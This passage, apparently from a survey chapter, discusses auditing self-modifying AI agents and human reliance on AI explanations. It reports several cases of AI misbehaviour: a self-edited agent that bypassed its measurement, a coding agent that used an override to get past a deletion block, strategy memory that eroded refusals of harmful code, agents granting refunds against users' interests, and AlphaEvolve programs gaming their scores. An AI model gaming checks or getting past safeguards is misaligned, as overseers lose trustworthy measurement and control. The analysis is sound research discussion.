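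Individual edits can be easy to follow. Version 24, which many later versions built on, replaced the command that overwrote whole files. The new command swaps a particular piece of text for another, and makes no change if the original text appears more than once. A programmer can see why this would help, since the agent no longer has to rewrite an entire file to change one line.

Zhang and colleagues say the archive provides "a traceable lineage of modifications for review". They also warn that repeated self-modification could lead to "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic". Both points seem right, because someone may understand every edit and still not understand how fifty of them work together.

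The lineage also doesn't establish which edits caused the improvement. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, its score will typically vary by about 6 percentage points from one run to the next, so a 6-point rise after an edit could be luck. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the strongest agents on 200 tasks. In a separate experiment on stopping agents from inventing tool results, the lineage showed that a version with a perfect score had bypassed the measurement instead of solving the problem.

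### Edits that come with predictions

An agent can also record why it made each edit, but the reason may be wrong. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, made these reasons testable by having the agent predict what each edit would do. (This is a different group from the Lin and colleagues who defined self-evolving agents.)

Their system changes only the harness. The model, GPT-5.4, stays fixed. With a single tool for running commands, it already solved 75.2% of the full SWE-bench Verified set, which shows how quickly the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0% became history. The edits were guided by Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each round has four steps:

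1. The coding agent attempts every task twice.
2. The system compares the results with the predictions from the previous round and reverts edits that didn't work.
3. A second agent reads the records and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed.
4. A third agent edits the harness and saves each change separately. For each one it states the failure, the suspected cause, the fix, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.

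The editing agent can't change the tests, the model's settings or the records of earlier runs.

In one task, the coding agent had to save a computer-generated image. It produced the right image, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up. The editing agent attributed the failure to the tidying, so it added an instruction to leave finished work alone and changed the command tool to block the deletion of files that had passed a final check. It predicted that these changes would fix four tasks. Three of them, including the image task, recovered in the next round, but the fourth, which involved setting up a web server, recovered only partly.

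The coding agent could still get past the block with an override. In a later round, it set up the web server correctly, then used the override to delete the web page. The editing agent removed the override for such files, and both attempts at the task then succeeded. The original explanation, that the coding agent destroyed its own finished work, was correct, but the first fix didn't always prevent this.

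The researchers chose this example from their most successful rounds. The full record is less impressive. Precision is the share of predictions that came true, and recall is the share of actual changes that the agent had predicted. Averaged over nine rounds, the results were:

| Prediction | Precision | By chance | Recall | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would be fixed | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
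| Tasks that would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent predicted fixes about five times as well as chance, but this comparison overstates its skill because the chance figures match what someone would get by guessing from all 89 tasks, including those that already passed every time and had nothing to fix. At a pass rate of 73%, about 48 of the 178 attempts fail, so between 24 and 48 tasks have room to improve. Someone guessing only among those tasks would be right about 12% to 24% of the time. The agent still did better than that, but by a smaller margin.

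It was much worse at predicting which tasks would break. Over the nine rounds it made 43 such predictions, and five were correct. Another 40 tasks broke that it had not predicted. Random guessing would have produced two or three correct predictions, and five or more roughly one time in ten, so the results are little evidence of foresight.

An agent's explanation of its own edit therefore seems useful as a hypothesis about what the edit will improve, but a poor guide to its side effects. A likely reason is that a failed attempt often shows what went wrong, while a successful one doesn't show which parts of the harness it depended on. Someone reviewing a proposed edit should probably look most closely at the tasks the agent didn't mention.

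Even a correct prediction doesn't prove that the agent named the right cause. A round usually contains several edits, and a task that fails half the time may pass twice by luck. The predictions also test only whether the edit does what the agent expected, and as with a chain of thought, the stated reason may not be what led the model to write the edit.

### Credit for a group of edits

Lin and colleagues also tested parts of the final harness by adding each one alone to the original version. The full harness raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%, a gain of 7.3 points. The stored lessons alone added 5.6 points, the tools 3.3, and the middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps) 2.2. The new instructions alone lowered the score by 2.3 points.

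The three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the full harness gained. Lin and colleagues think several parts push the agent to make the same final checks, so it wastes time repeating them when the parts are combined. On the hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with the stored lessons alone and 53.3% with the full harness. So the credit an edit deserves depends on which other edits are present, much as an attribution depends on its baseline. With only 89 tasks, differences of two or three points could also be noise.

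All of these results come from one campaign of ten rounds. The precision of the predicted fixes ranged from almost zero in some rounds to almost perfect in others, so another campaign could produce quite a different average. The editing agent also improved the harness on the same 89 tasks used to measure the improvement. The finished harness raised the scores of models from three other families by 5.1 to 10.1 points, which is some evidence that the gains were general. But the model stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test an agent that retrains itself.

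### Comparing two sets of weights

When an agent retrains its model, running the old and new versions on the same inputs will show where their behaviour differs. Finding out what changed inside the model is harder. One could train a sparse autoencoder on each version and compare the two lists of features. But even autoencoders trained on the same network can share fewer than half of their features, so many of the differences might have nothing to do with the retraining.

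A **crosscoder** learns one list of features for both versions. It runs them on the same text, takes activations $h_A$ from the old version and $h_B$ from the new one, and computes a single set of feature strengths $z_i$. It then rebuilds both sets of activations:

$$\hat h_A = \sum_i z_i a_i, \qquad \hat h_B = \sum_i z_i b_i.$$

Feature $i$ has the direction $a_i$ in the old version and $b_i$ in the new one. The standard form of training minimises

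$$\|h_A-\hat h_A\|^2 + \|h_B-\hat h_B\|^2 + \alpha\sum_i z_i\big(\|a_i\|+\|b_i\|\big).$$

If $a_i$ and $b_i$ have similar lengths, the feature is present in both versions. If $a_i$ has shrunk to zero, the feature appears to be new.

A feature can look new when it has only become stronger. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the new version's activations and 0.1 to the old version's, and the penalty weight $\alpha$ is 0.3. Giving the feature a direction of the right length in the old version would remove an error of $0.1^2 = 0.01$ but add a penalty of $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$. Training therefore sets that direction to zero, so the feature seems to be missing from the old version.

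The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. A shared feature with strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in each version has a penalty of $2\alpha$, the same total as two separate features, one for each version. The crosscoder may then list one feature as lost and another as gained even though nothing has changed.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports both problems in a comparison of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with its chat-trained version. Many features that seemed unique to the chat version were also in the original. The researchers got better results by limiting how many features could be active instead of penalising their strength. Under this limit, a shared feature takes up one place if it is kept whole and two if it is split, so training favours keeping it whole. The features that still looked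 specific to chat included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

A good control would be to run a crosscoder on two identical copies of a model, because any feature it assigns to only one copy must be an artefact. Even when a feature is really new, researchers can't tell whether it explains a new behaviour until they change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes too. A system that retrains every night would also need a new comparison every day.

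### Changes that nobody intended

An update can also change behaviour that it wasn't meant to affect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent collect strategies during three rounds of ordinary software tasks, without changing its weights. With the strategies in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

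Someone comparing the agent's memory before and after would have found advice drawn from software tasks, which doesn't seem like a reason to stop refusing. The baseline agent had no stored strategies, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the advice and how much from the longer prompt.

Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after training on tasks they had generated themselves. When they tested two of these models every ten steps over 200 steps of training, the decline was gradual. A reviewer who compared each version only with the one before it could easily approve every update.

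An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory. If past refunds earned good ratings, a support agent may start offering refunds to customers who didn't ask for one. In 40 test cases across sales, service, medicine and finance, several then-leading models made this kind of mistake more than 60% of the time, choosing actions that had been rated well before but worked against the user or the business. The researchers wrote the agents' histories by hand, so the result shows that agents can drift this way but not how often they do in practice.

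An explanation of why an agent refuses harmful requests should be retested after every update, even one that only adds advice about fixing bugs.

### Replaying a decision

Recording the agent's steps makes this kind of investigation possible. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, software that stores everything an agent does in a log that can only grow. Each entry records what happened, which component did it, when, and which earlier entry caused it. Changes to the agent's rules go into the same log.

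ActiveGraph also saves every response from the model and the tools. To replay a run, it uses the saved responses instead of calling the model again, so it reaches the same state. In strict mode, it stops at the first event that differs from the record. An investigator can also branch off partway through a run. For example, changing one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run requires new model calls only from step 150 onward.

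In a demonstration, the software produced research memos on three companies. The run had 671 events, and a reader could trace each claim in the memos back to the model call that produced it. Repeated runs gave identical logs, but the demonstration used model and tool responses saved in advance, so the matching logs show only that the bookkeeping works. Nakajima suggests that the design would suit self-improving agents but doesn't test one.

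A replay shows what the agent did, but not why the model gave the responses it did. To investigate the March refusal, the shop could branch off just before it and get 20 new answers from the model with a memory entry it suspects and 20 without it. If the agent refuses 18 times with the entry and three times without it, the entry clearly affects whether the agent refuses. The shop can do this only if it still has the March model, because saved responses don't show how the model would have answered a different prompt.

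### Protecting the record and undoing edits

An agent that edits its own code might damage the log or the program that would restore an earlier version. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) protects both from the agent. The agent can add to the log but can't alter or delete it, and a separate program decides whether to activate new code. Operators can roll back the code, the stored data and the working environment separately, so they can remove a bad edit while keeping the record of what it did.

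By default, the separate program checks only that the new code builds, so it would accept an edit that makes the agent worse. Krentsel and colleagues compared Exo with an agent that started out the same but couldn't edit itself. On new tasks from two benchmarks, self-editing lowered the cost of using the model by 35% to 61%, with similar accuracy. The researchers call the edits interpretable because developers can inspect the changed code, but this comparison didn't test whether developers understand what the changes do.

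Rolling back to an old snapshot also removes every good edit made since. Undoing a single edit avoids this but needs more information. If an edit changed a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new code contains only the 60, so undoing it requires a record of the 30. If an edit inserted a step into a sequence, undoing it requires knowing the earlier order.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model's instructions for undoing its own edits fail. The model wrote edits for 600 simulated tasks, with instructions for undoing each edit. Of the 478 edits that worked, 197 (about 41%) had instructions that failed a check of whether they restored the previous state from a range of starting points.

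The main obstacle was the set of commands available for writing those instructions. With the original commands, even a reference program with privileged information could undo only 48 of the 197 edits. With a larger set, which could restore files and the order of steps, it could undo 191. These tests covered only the simulated state of the harness. In a real deployment, undoing an edit wouldn't recall an email the agent had already sent.

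## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A shop that kept the right records could truthfully explain to a customer why its agent refused her refund in March, but she might still be unable to tell whether the refusal was a mistake. A false explanation might also satisfy her completely. Tests of faithfulness don't measure whether an explanation helps or satisfies the person who receives it, so researchers also run experiments in which people have to use explanations to complete a task.

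### Readable models and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear formula. In the main design, the formula had either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and people could either read its weights or see only its predictions. The two-input and eight-input versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

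People who could read the two-input formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who couldn't see inside the eight-input version, even though everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly. The model adds \$350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms gets \$700,000 for the two extra ones. In the first two experiments, people who could read the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though they seemed to have the best chance of noticing the mistake. The researchers suspect that the numbers distracted them from the apartment itself.

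Two changes seemed to help. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could read its weights no longer did worse than the others. In the fourth, those who could read the weights did worse again unless a message warned everyone that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The weights helped the researchers work out which apartments the model would overprice, but the researchers had time and were looking for faults. A readable model may therefore help an auditor more than someone making a dozen quick decisions. The size of an explanation may also matter less than it seems. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of inputs in an explanation affected people's ability to pick the more accurate model.

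### Overreliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. An explanation that makes all advice more convincing will reduce underreliance and increase overreliance.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies could easily miss this problem. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI system that explained its advice. The system alone was right 87% of the time. When the system is that much better than the people, anything that makes them defer to it will look like an improvement.

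Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate: classifying beer or book reviews as positive or negative, and answering questions from a law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people, though many failed the screening test. Everyone who got help from the system saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

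On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the system alone was 84% accurate. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% when LIME highlighted the words behind the recommendation, which isn't a significant difference. Explanations prepared by a person did no better. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the system's chosen answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, though, explanations helped even when the system was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes.

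The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the other answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Improving was hard because the system still got about 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set right. Rejecting all 25 answers would have added more errors than it removed, so people had to work out which seven or so were wrong.

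Later research has found at most a small average benefit. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. In the beer experiment, where a standard deviation was about 5 percentage points, that would be less than half a percentage point. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of the benefit probably comes from the advice.

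The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. People's thinking habits may not matter much either. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of its own experiment, reports that people who enjoy effortful thinking were no more accurate than others.

Haag's analysis covers only classification tasks, and he excluded studies that gave explanations after a task to help people learn for the next one. An explanation that doesn't improve the current decision could still teach someone to make a better one later. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should test for learning explicitly. The experiment with four grandmasters did this on a very small scale.

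### When a language model explains its answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (not the Kim who developed TCAV) tested the kind of explanation that chatbots now give by default. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in 2024 with GPT-4o. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

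| Shown with the answer | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed with Theta when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time.

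Whether sources or explanations help more depends on how often the assistant is right. When half of Theta's answers were wrong, people were right 53% of the time with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right 72% of the time with explanations and 69% with sources. Someone who always agreed with Theta would have been right 90% of the time. Users may not know how reliable the assistant is, and if it keeps changing itself, their experience from last month may no longer apply.

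The researchers got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct. Because ChatGPT was justifying an answer somebody else had picked, its text did not show how a model would reach that answer. When there were no sources, people rated these justifications 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.52 for justifications of right answers.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million out of 430 million, come to about half. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it comes from only three questions and the researchers didn't introduce the contradictions on purpose. It also suggests that if developers train models to write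 more consistently, users will lose a useful warning sign unless the answers improve as well.

Letting people ask questions about a model's explanations doesn't necessarily help. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes a study of an assistant that discusses these explanations with the user. Overreliance increased, partly because users had more trust and felt they understood more. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes adapting explanations to the user, for instance by giving supporting explanations when the user's trust is low. That makes sense, because supporting explanations wouldn't help someone who already trusts the system too much.

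### What mathematicians looked at in AlphaEvolve

People who work with an evolving system have more control than the participants in these experiments, because they can change the question and check the result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months. They set up more than 2,300 experiments, and some of the work led to published papers.

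One difficulty was specifying what they wanted. A mathematician was looking for a small set of hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) that together cut every edge of a shape. The score rewarded only complete solutions, so it didn't distinguish near misses from other failures. Partial credit would help, but the mathematician warned that cutting 99% of the edges might be a very different problem from cutting all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for missed edges, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

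Another difficulty was that the score could rise without real progress. One program created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. A participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Small gains could also be due to luck.

The interface was designed to catch such problems early. An assistant turned a description of the problem into a starting program and a scoring function, usually with code to draw the results. The user could then do a small test run, while another AI tool checked the setup for known loopholes. During the search, a dashboard showed a chart of the best scores, a family tree of the programs, pictures of what they constructed, and short AI-written summaries of their strategies.

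The mathematicians mostly relied on the chart, the constructions and the pictures, because a program could be over a thousand lines long. The summaries were vague but helped them decide which programs to examine. Sometimes, after a search had found a good solution, they left it running to see whether it would find a simpler one. They also had trouble telling their own experiments apart, and one asked for a tree of the changes made from one experiment to the next.

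A picture of a construction shows what the program found, but not how. That is often enough for a mathematician, who can check the construction and look for the idea in it. However, the researchers work for Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve, and they had no comparison group. They acknowledge limited evidence that the diagnostic tools work. The study is a good record of what experts choose to look at, but it can't show how much the summaries or pictures improved their results.

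### What the law requires

A person refused credit has no dashboard and usually can't run the model. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that the customer might not be able to pay. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. On 27 February 2025, the European Court of Justice ruled that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data.

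The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula or a description of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

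Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers certain high-risk uses, including credit scoring, where the decision significantly affects someone. The organisation that uses the system has to provide the explanation, even if an employee makes the final decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

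Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December date applies to credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and it seems doubtful that people can rely on it before the rules for those systems take effect.

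Of the methods described so far, a short list of rules that itself makes the decision fits these requirements best, because the lender can state the rule that applied. A counterfactual matches the Court's suggestion, although a single one reveals little about the general procedure. Counterfactuals did poorly in Haag's analysis, but that matters less here because the studies it covered measured how well people classified things with AI advice, not whether an applicant understood a refusal.

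An attribution could identify the main elements of a decision if the lender also says whom it compared the applicant with. A surrogate is riskier because it may describe principles that the lender's model never applied. A language model's account of its own decision carries the same risk. Circuit tracing is meant to recover the procedure the model actually used, but its graphs are far too complicated to send to a customer.

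A correct explanation of an earlier decision stays correct after the model is updated, but advice based on it can become outdated, as happened to the applicant who raised her income and then found that the threshold had moved. Neither the Court's ruling nor Article 86 deals with this directly. A lender could at least date each explanation and test the suggested change on the current model before sending the explanation.

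People may also keep using an explanation after the model has changed. In a pilot for their third apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could read the two-input formula made estimates close to the model's before they saw its prediction, apparently because they had learned the weights. If an update cut the value the model assigned to a bathroom from \$350,000 to \$100,000, the people who best understood the old model might be the most confident in their wrong guesses about the new one.
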